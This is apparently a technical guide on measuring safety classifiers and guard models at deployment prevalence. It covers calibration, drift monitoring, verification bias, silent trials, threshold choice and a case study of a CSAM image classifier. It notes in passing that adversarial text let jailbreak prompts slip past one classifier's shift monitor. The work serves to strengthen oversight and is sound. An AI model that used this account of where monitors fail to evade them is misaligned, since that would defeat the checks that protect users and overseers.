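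| Group | Conversations | Harmful | False flags | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry researchers | 20,000 | 2 | 5,200 | 26% | 0.03% |
| Everyone else | 9,980,000 | 998 | 4,800 | 0.05% | 16% |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The researchers receive more than half of all false flags. If flags are independent, a researcher who starts five conversations a day has a 78 percent chance of at least one false flag each day, while another user with the same habits would go more than a year on average before getting one. A calibration curve fitted to all traffic would give every flag an 8.3 percent chance of being right, which is about half the true figure for most users and 240 times the true figure for the researchers.

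An ordinary test would probably miss this. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about ten from chemistry researchers and about five false flags in total, two or three of them on the researchers' conversations. To find the problem, the developer has to test specialist traffic separately.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical tests have this problem too. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity or location of their disease. This is now called the spectrum effect.

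Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a simulation to explain how a test's error rates can change when a disease becomes rarer. A person has the disease if some quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a cut-off, and the test measures that quantity with some error. The test therefore mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off, and its error rates depend on how many such people there are. When the whole population's average falls, the disease becomes rarer and the remaining cases lie closer to the cut-off. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises.

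The choice of study participants can matter as much as prevalence. In a hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97 percent. In a general population, where mild and ambiguous cases are common, they are 72 and 92 percent. If 10 percent of a patient's group have an infection, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection based on the clinic figures, but 50 percent based on the general-population figures. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so Bayes' rule can't remove the difference.

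Reviews of real tests support this, though the pattern isn't universal. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found a statistically significant association in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no systematic trend. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from 6,909 studies, and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity as well as lower specificity.

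By analogy, a safety classifier may miss more harmful items in traffic than in an enriched test set, while wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. Prevalence itself doesn't cause the change. Leeflang and colleagues attribute it to factors such as the mix of patients, which can affect both prevalence and accuracy. If a developer enriches the test set only by duplicating harmful items, both error rates stay the same. If the developer picks unusually clear or difficult items, the error rates change, and whether they rise or fall depends on which kind was picked.

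### When the underlying model changes

Updating a language model can also change the activations that probes and similar classifiers read, even for identical text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how much change such a classifier can tolerate.

They took 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and turned each into an embedding, a list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers from a Qwen language model. They trained logistic regression on these embeddings, then froze it and added increasing amounts of noise to the test embeddings to imitate model updates. At a noise level of 0.02, AUC fell from 85 to 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72 percent of its errors with confidence above 0.8. A team that tracked only average confidence could easily have missed the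 failure. Changing the prior could not have repaired it, because the scores no longer ranked toxic comments above the others.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often real updates do this. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may produce different changes from their artificial noise. The noise was also probably much larger than they describe. They equate a level of 0.02 with turning an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds an independent random error of that size to each coordinate. Across 896 coordinates, the errors combine to about 60 percent of the embedding's length, which turns it by about 30 degrees.

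The advice to retest and retrain after every model update is sensible anyway, and it is easy to follow for a probe. The developer can run the stored, labelled training texts through the new model and fit the probe again. The threshold and any calibration also need refitting, because the new scores may have a different scale even if they rank texts just as well.

### Detecting shifts after launch

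Labels arrive slowly, so monitoring unlabelled scores could give an earlier warning. Leong tested a monitoring system based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference set. For instance, if 5 percent of reference scores and 40 percent of recent ones are above 0.3, the gap is at least 0.35. The system raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit set using harmless streams.

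Leong ran 800 tests, combining four classifiers, five types of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The system detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8 percent of tests. With the shorter window, detection took 39.7 prompts on average.

These conditions were easy because most prompts after the change were harmful, so the alarm responded to a huge jump in prevalence as well as to new wording. The tests did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. In a separate simulation, the same statistic detected the change 80 percent of the time only when about 20 percent of the stream came from the new source. Methods that accumulate small deviations reached the same detection rate when only 4 percent did, but took more than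 900 prompts. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is normally harmful, even a hundredfold increase would bring the share to only 1 percent.

False alarms are also frequent at scale. Across the four classifiers, 2 to 9.5 percent of harmless 500-prompt streams set off an alarm. At those rates, a service that handled 10 million prompts a day and checked them in consecutive streams of 500 would get 400 to 1,900 false alarms daily. When Leong mixed several kinds of harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Resetting the limit on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. A useful alarm therefore needs a reference set drawn from real traffic and much longer windows.

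Attackers can also avoid changing the score distribution. Leong streamed 22 prompts with text added to fool one classifier. That classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier scored most of the prompts as low as harmless ones. A different classifier gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78. Comparing two classifiers may therefore reveal some attacks that one classifier misses, though this test was very small.

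After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt through conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. It works in three steps:

1. For each labelled calibration item, calculate one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Find the value that about 90 percent of these results don't exceed.
3. For a new item, keep every label whose result is no higher than that value, and abstain unless exactly one label remains.

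If new items resemble the calibration items, the set contains the true label about 90 percent of the time, a share called coverage. When the mix of features changes, the system gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic, which moves the cut-off. This weighting corrects for covariate shift, just as the prior correction corrects for prior shift.

The reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. The weights come from a model trained to tell old embeddings from new ones. With thousands of numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, that model can use even chance differences to separate the two groups perfectly. Every calibration item is then scored as completely unlike the new traffic and gets the same minimum weight, so the reweighting has no effect. Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5 to 88.5 percent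 for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this remedy on the other shifts. The calibration items were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so this was not a clean test of covariate shift.

### Testing whether only prevalence changed

Prior shift has a consequence that a developer can check without labels. The scores in traffic must be a mixture of the harmful and harmless score distributions from validation data, and the same proportions must fit at every threshold. Suppose a classifier has these rates:

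| Threshold | True positive rate in validation | False positive rate in validation | Flag rate in traffic | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.56% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The last column comes from the Rogan-Gladen formula. Traffic has only one true prevalence, so if the validation rates are accurate, something other than prevalence must have changed. The probable cause is a new kind of harmless content with moderately high scores. González and colleagues describe a related method that estimates prevalence by fitting the whole mixture at once. A poor fit also indicates that more than prevalence has changed.

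A good fit doesn't prove that the assumption is right, particularly when harm is rare. Suppose attackers adapt and halve the true positive rate of the classifier in the original example, from 90 to 45 percent, while its false positive rate stays at 1 percent. The flag rate falls only from 1.0089 to 1.0044 percent, a difference that ordinary daily variation would hide. Unlabelled scores can therefore help detect changes in harmless traffic, but they provide almost no information about changes in harmful traffic.

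Checking whether the true positive rate has changed requires labels, including labels for items the classifier did not flag. If a random sample contains 25 harmful items and the true positive rate is still 90 percent, the classifier should catch 22 or 23 of them. It would catch 18 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a change. However, finding 25 harmful items takes as much labelling as estimating prevalence does.

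The developer can also use a labelled sample to test the corrected scores directly, by fitting a slope and an intercept to the corrected log-odds. If only prevalence changed and the original scores were calibrated, the slope should be near 1 and the intercept near 0. If only the intercept is wrong, the cause may be a wrong estimate of prevalence or a factorizable joint shift, and the new intercept corrects for either. If the slope is not near 1, or if different topics need different intercepts, adding a single constant to the log-odds won't correct the scores. Fitting separate intercepts for topics such as chemistry can help if each topic has enough labelled harmful items.

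González and colleagues warn that the condition behind prior shift is "difficult to fulfil or verify", and none of the six prevalence-estimation methods they tested was robust to every shift they simulated. Without that condition, a labelled random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of prevalence, and labelling flagged items still shows the current threshold's precision on current traffic. Reviewers can also still use the classifier's ranking if labels confirm that harm is more common at higher scores.

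Lasting improvement usually requires new training data. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding examples of them to the training data and retraining. When the policy changes, the developer has to relabel the affected examples before retraining, because their labels follow the old policy.

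## Measuring performance at deployment prevalence

A test on data enriched with harmful content can make the wrong classifier look better even when it measures the false positive and false negative rates correctly. Most summary statistics weight those two rates by the proportions of harmful and benign content in the test set, which are very different from the proportions in deployment.

### One pair of classifiers, scored twice

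Suppose classifier A has a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, while classifier B has rates of 70 and 0.02 percent. The table shows how both perform on a test set of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, and on a day's traffic of 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Measure | A, test set | B, test set | A, traffic | B, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
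| Accuracy | 96.5% | 85.0% | 98.0% | 99.98% |
| F1 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 37.8% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 99.97% | 0.5% | 25.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.965 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.850 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is higher for A on the test set and for B in traffic, but it is a poor guide in traffic because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.99 percent, more than either A or B. The ranking by F1 also reverses. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct flags, FP false flags and FN misses. Classifier A makes 100 false flags on the test set and about 200,000 in traffic, where they far outnumber its correct flags.

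Precision ranks B first at any prevalence, because the order depends only on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. On the test set the difference looks trivial, at two percentage points, but in traffic B's flags are about 55 times as likely to be right as the other classifier's.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on prevalence, but it has a different weakness. For a classifier that gives only a flag or no flag, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the specificity, which is higher for A at every prevalence. With full scores, the AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. Rates below 0.1 percent make up a thousandth of that range, so catching everything at those rates instead of nothing adds at most 0.001 to the AUC.

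A might still be the better choice if the harm is terrible enough. It catches 250 more harmful conversations a day than B, with about 790 extra false flags for each additional one caught. The table also compares the models at only one threshold each, so it doesn't show which model is better. If A's threshold were raised until its false positive rate matched B's, A might catch more harmful conversations than B.

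Some test sets contain no harmless items. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of an image generator and its safeguards using prompts OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. The main model showed a forbidden image for 1.09 percent of the prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that the figures don't represent how often such prompts arise in production. Because the test includes no ordinary requests, it also can't measure how often the safeguards block harmless ones.

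### Measures for rare harms

The simplest remedy is to take only the two error rates from the test set and calculate precision for a stated prevalence. If a developer publishes only precision, a reader can still convert it by applying the prior correction to the odds that a flag is right. For example, a precision of 99 percent on an evenly split test set becomes 9 percent when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. Developers rarely know the true prevalence well, so it makes sense to give figures for several values. The conversion assumes that the error rates carry over to traffic, which they often don't.

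To compare models, a developer can set each one's threshold to give the same low false positive rate, then compare true positive rates. But this comparison is noisy. With 5,000 harmless test items, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means five false flags, so the five or six highest-scoring harmless items determine the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues found this measure too noisy for their low-cost monitors, and the ordinary area unreliable at low false positive rates. They instead measured the area on a logarithmic scale, for false positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1. If TPR(f) is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of f, the area divided by the width of the range is

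(1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

This metric averages the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, giving equal weight to each tenfold change in the false positive rate. The range from 0.1 to 1 percent therefore gets half of the weight, whereas on a linear scale it would get only 9 percent.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose monitor X catches 40 percent of harmful prompts throughout the lower half of the range, as measured on the logarithmic scale, and 98 percent throughout the upper half, while monitor Y catches 70 and 90 percent. X has the higher average on the ordinary scale, 93 percent to 88, but Y has the higher average on the logarithmic scale, 80 percent to 69.

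Validation loss, measured on data resembling the training set, would also have misled the researchers. Monitors made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test of unfamiliar attacks. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the large model's size, so a team that selected models by validation loss might have rejected one of the best options.

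False positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent are still too high for the rarest harms, since even at 0.1 percent most flags would be wrong. The researchers did expect much lower rates on typical traffic, because many of their harmless test prompts looked harmful. Measuring rates below 0.1 percent would take far more harmless examples.

### How many harmless examples a test needs

Classifier B falsely flagged one of the 5,000 harmless conversations in the test set, a false positive rate of 0.02 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.0005 to 0.11 percent. B's precision in traffic could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 93 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

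By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no false flags to show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.01 percent. A classifier whose true rate is only somewhat below that limit will often fail this test. Allowing a few false flags makes it more likely to pass, but the test then needs more examples, and the developer has to choose the number of allowed flags in advance.

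| False flags allowed | Harmless examples needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

A classifier whose true false positive rate is exactly 0.01 percent will almost always fail a test to certify that the rate is below 0.01 percent, however many examples the developer collects. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 20 percent takes about 250,000 harmless examples.

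Measuring performance at deployment prevalence takes relatively little work, because the examples can come from ordinary traffic and reviewers need to read only what the classifier flags. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would make 22 or 23 correct flags and about 25 false ones in a random sample of 250,000 conversations. Reviewers could read all the flagged conversations in an afternoon.

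The examples must also be independent. If a developer generates 30,000 harmless prompts from 300 templates, a classifier that passes one prompt from a template will probably pass the rest, so the effective sample size is closer to 300.

### What calibration benchmarks measure

Similar problems affect expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues measured it for their nine guard models on twelve public datasets. The table gives each model's average ECE in percent, before recalibration and after temperature scaling or contextual calibration. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a small benchmark.

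| Guard model | Prompts, original | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, original | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
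| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Most of the gains were small, and no method brought any model's average below 10 percent. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine models worse at judging responses.

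Calibration error varied widely around the averages. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 9.0 percent on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1 percent on the harmful requests in HarmBench. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 of 92.8 percent, but had a calibration error of 34.9 percent. Calibration on responses also depended on which model had written them. Llama-Guard's error was 10.5 percent on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4 percent on replies from Solar.

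Some guard models had trouble classifying responses partly because their output still depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced every response with a single space, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9 percent after safe prompts but 16.4 percent after unsafe ones.

ECE depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2 percent on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1 percent on HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's dataset, which includes harmless text. Because WildGuard leans so strongly towards "safe" on an empty prompt, the method multiplies its predicted odds of harm by about 199 for every item. This produces near-perfect calibration scores when every item is harmful, but it would greatly overestimate harm in real traffic, where most items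 are harmless.

A low ECE in traffic isn't reassuring either. Suppose the service's original classifier, which has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, reports 99 percent confidence in every verdict, whether or not it flags the conversation. On an evenly split test set, 94.5 percent of its verdicts are right, so its ECE is 4.5 percent. In traffic, where 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, 98.999 percent are right and its ECE falls to about 0.001 percent. Yet only 0.9 percent of the conversations it flags with 99 percent confidence are harmful. ECE averages the flags together with millions of correct "safe" verdicts, so the errors in the flags barely affect it. A more useful check compares the average score of flagged items with the share that reviewers confirm.

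Newer guard models do better on the standard measure of calibration error, though not uniformly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an error of 4.3 percent for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5 percent after temperature scaling. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error of the models compared, at 8.75 percent. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers, but its confidence was less reliable. The comparison also measured how often each model was wrong with more than 90 percent confidence, which is more relevant to automatic decisions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports on training guard models to give the same verdict when a text is reworded. This training cut the Llama Guard models' calibration error by 35 to 40 percent, but the two Llama Guard 3 models still had errors of about 23 and 26 percent on one benchmark.

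*UniGuard* (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on development data still works on unfamiliar benchmarks. The guard decided a case only when its confidence exceeded the threshold, and passed the rest to a person or a stronger model. It decided 73 to 78 percent of cases on three such benchmarks when trained with an added calibration loss. Without that loss, it had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, so its score mostly reflected easy cases. Any score for a system that can defer should therefore be reported with the share of cases the system decides.

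All of these figures come from test sets, so they don't tell us what a score of 0.9 would mean in traffic.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. A model card describes how a model works, how its developer tested it and where it is weak. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into one of them. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for this kind of classifier before.

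OpenAI separates offline evaluation, on a held-out set of labelled images, from online evaluation, on images that users upload, and explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. A difference in prevalence would be enough to cause this. A service's harmless images may also be easier or harder to classify than those in the held-out set.

For the online comparison, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 percent as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

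The drop in false flags depends on the old tool's precision. If 5 percent of its flags were correct, false flags fell by about half. If 40 percent were correct, they fell by 80 percent. The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52 percent, because the new tool's precision would then exceed 100 percent.

This kind of comparison doesn't require knowing how much abuse there is. On the same traffic, the ratio of the amounts of abuse the two tools find equals the ratio of their true positive rates, because the unknown total cancels. The new classifier's true positive rate is therefore about the same as the old one's, but the comparison would look the same whether both rates were 95 percent or 50 percent.

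Three early partners reported results that measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This is an enforcement outcome, which could be lower than precision if the company confirms some cases without banning anyone, or higher if it bans some people for other reasons. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a true positive rate for one type of material.

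The first two figures wouldn't show that the classifier worked better at fal, even if both were precision at the same threshold. A precision of 72 percent corresponds to odds of 2.6, and one of 25 percent to odds of 0.33. If abuse were about eight times as common among fal's images, that alone would explain the difference. Another service can't use either figure to predict its own results without knowing how its traffic compares.

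The card also gives results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for the first group, about 39 percent, was therefore roughly two and a half to four times the rates for the others. An overall figure could easily hide this gap. If one abusive image in ten had the tag and the classifier caught 87 percent of the rest, its overall true positive rate would still be 84 percent.

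Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the gap a serious concern about unequal protection and credit OpenAI with making it visible. They say OpenAI should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They also point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because the other developers publish no such figures. They add that American racial categories don't measure how people look. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, so their praise is not wholly independent.

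ROOST adds that performance was weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested video. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that teams without such details set thresholds incorrectly, assign reviewers to the wrong work and sometimes abandon their tools. A team that knows which material a tool handles poorly can send more of it to human reviewers.

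### Verification bias

If reviewers read only flagged items, they learn the classifier's precision but not its recall, because they never see the harmful items it missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias." On the service above, reviewers would confirm 900 harmful conversations a day and have no direct evidence of the other 100. If users reported 20 of those, the service would know of 920 harmful conversations, and the classifier's recall would appear to be 98 percent instead of 90.

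Test sets can inherit this bias. About 2,500 of the harmful prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used for testing came from red-teamers' attacks on an earlier system. The researchers kept only attacks whose responses that system's output classifier had flagged as harmful. The test therefore omits any attack whose harmful response the classifier missed, and those attacks may matter most.

OpenAI trained and evaluated its image classifier on data from past cases held by NCMEC, all of which somebody had detected. If existing tools miss some kinds of abuse image and nobody reports them, a true positive rate measured on past cases will probably be too high. ROOST makes the related point that hotline statistics reflect how much companies detect and report, so they may rise as tools improve even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

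The remedy is to label some unflagged items as well and estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed, but this estimate is imprecise when harm is rare. If labellers found nothing harmful in the earlier sample of 30,000 unflagged conversations, the classifier could still be missing about 990, so recall could be as low as 48 percent. To show that recall is at least 80 percent, they would need to read about 132,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. Since the classifier actually misses 100 a day, that would happen only about one time in four.

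Sampling by score helps find near misses. If 80 of the 100 missed conversations are among the 100,000 that scored just below the threshold, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of those would find about eight, but none of the other 20, which the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

Harmful items found without the classifier's help give a second estimate of its recall. If users of a social platform report 50 harmful posts without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and the classifier had flagged 45 of them, its recall is about 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 78 to 97 percent. The estimate is too high if users and the classifier both tend to notice the most blatant posts. This method is also less useful for a chatbot, because the only person who sees a harmful conversation may be the user who wanted the harmful content and is unlikely to report it.

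### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a developer runs a new classifier on live traffic and records its scores without acting on them. A badly chosen threshold therefore doesn't harm users, and the developer can try many thresholds on the same scores. The developer can also measure the flag rate and precision on the service's own traffic, which isn't possible with an enriched test set.

Reviewers can efficiently compare the recall of a new classifier with that of the one already in use by reading only the images on which the two disagree. Suppose the old classifier flags 10,000 images, the new one flags 5,200, and both flag 4,000 of the same images. Reviewers then read the 6,000 images that only the old one flagged and the 1,200 that only the new one flagged. If they find 50 abusive images in each group, the two classifiers have equal recall on that traffic. Reading a random sample of each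 group would give an estimate with less work.

The trial has to run long enough to include some harmful conversations. A large service may need only hours. If a service has 20,000 conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with 90 percent recall would take about two weeks to correctly flag 25 of the harmful ones.

Existing safeguards normally stay on during a silent trial, which complicates the comparison. If the old classifier blocks a request before the model answers, there is no response for the new one to score. A silent trial also doesn't test how people adapt. Attackers get no refusals from the new classifier, so they have no reason to reword their requests to evade it, and its recall may fall once it starts blocking them.

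## Choosing the threshold

A silent trial gives a developer the flag rate and precision at many thresholds. To pick one, the developer needs a rule for trading missed harm against false flags. The usual choices are to minimise the expected loss from errors, to cap the false positive rate, or to flag only as many items as reviewers can read. If the scores rank items well, these rules all flag the same items first and differ only in how many they flag.

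### Minimising expected cost

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless item and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If an item has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Here p is the probability after correction for the deployment rate. The same condition in odds is p/(1 − p) > C_FP/C_FN. Because the odds of harm equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, dividing both sides by the prior odds gives

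likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag and 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, an item should be flagged when its likelihood ratio is at least about 10. For a model trained on data split evenly between harmful and harmless items, that is a score of 0.91. If 1 item in a million is harmful, the required ratio rises to 1,000 and the score to 0.999. The table gives the required score in other cases.

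| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Harm in 1 of 100 items | Harm in 1 of 10,000 | Harm in 1 of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false flag, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. If half the training data is harmful but only 1 in 10,000 items in deployment is, the default threshold of 0.5 treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false flag. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, which amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to flag an item. This treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag if 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, and about 100,000 times as bad if 1 in a million is.

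The rule can lead to very low precision. At a cost ratio of 1,000, it flags items with only a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. It also ranks classifier A from the earlier comparison above classifier B, because A makes about 790 extra false flags for each additional harmful conversation it catches, which is below the 1,000 that the ratio allows.

Only differences in cost matter, so C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a harmless item compared with leaving it alone. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. Suppose a bank loses a profit of 1 when it refuses a good borrower and loses 5 when it lends to a bad one. It should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above 1 in 6. If the bank counts the lost profit as a cost of refusing and again as a gain from lending, the threshold rises to 2 in 7. A safety team would make the same mistake if it counted a blocked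 user's subscription as a cost of blocking and again as a gain from not blocking.

The harm from an error can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15 percent, but a $10,000 payment if it is above 2 percent. A safety classifier could likewise use a lower threshold for a detailed weapons protocol than for a vague question about the same weapon.

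The formula needs accurate probabilities. If a model's scores rank items well but are too extreme, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by experiment. The developer can calculate the expected cost per item at each candidate threshold and choose the lowest:

C_FN × prevalence × (1 − TPR) + C_FP × (1 − prevalence) × FPR

### Capping the false positive rate

The Neyman-Pearson rule, which comes from statistical hypothesis testing, avoids putting a price on errors. The developer sets a limit α on the false positive rate and catches as much harm as possible within it:

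maximise TPR, subject to FPR ≤ α

The best solution again flags items with a likelihood ratio above some value. If we group items with the same features, flagging a group uses up part of the allowance α equal to the group's share of all harmless items, and raises the true positive rate by the group's share of all harmful items. The gain in true positive rate per unit of allowance is therefore the group's likelihood ratio, so the developer should use the allowance on the groups with the highest ratios first. Replacing a flagged group with an unflagged one that uses the same allowance then cannot raise the true positive rate.

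This argument doesn't depend on prevalence, so the developer can set the threshold without knowing it. Minimising the total error rate does require knowing it. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains that the total error rate weights each kind of error by how common its class is. This is why a classifier that never flags anything can look so accurate in deployment traffic.

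Judging whether the cap is acceptable does require knowing the prevalence. Suppose the service with 10 million conversations a day caps its false positive rate at 0.1 percent and catches 70 percent of harmful conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier makes 700 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones a day, a precision of 6.5 percent. If 1 in a million is harmful, it makes only 7 correct flags a day and still about 10,000 false ones. If the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 100, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag in the first case, and 10,000 times as bad in the second.

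The developer also sees only the false positive rate in a sample, and the true rate may be higher. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, half from each class. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false positive rate at or below 5 percent. The true rate exceeded 5 percent about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

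Their remedy is to set aside n harmless examples that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is then at most

sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the smallest k that keeps this chance below a tolerance δ, such as 5 percent. Even the highest score (k = n) works only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the method needs at least

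n = log δ / log(1 − α)

For a cap of 0.1 percent and a tolerance of 5 percent, the minimum is 2,995 harmless examples, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three. With so few examples, the threshold must be set at the highest harmless score, so the classifier may miss a lot of harmful content. With 100,000 examples, the threshold can be low enough to flag about 83 of them.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of these methods, gives two reasons to prefer a cap to the cost rule. The cost rule requires knowing the costs, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on either error rate.

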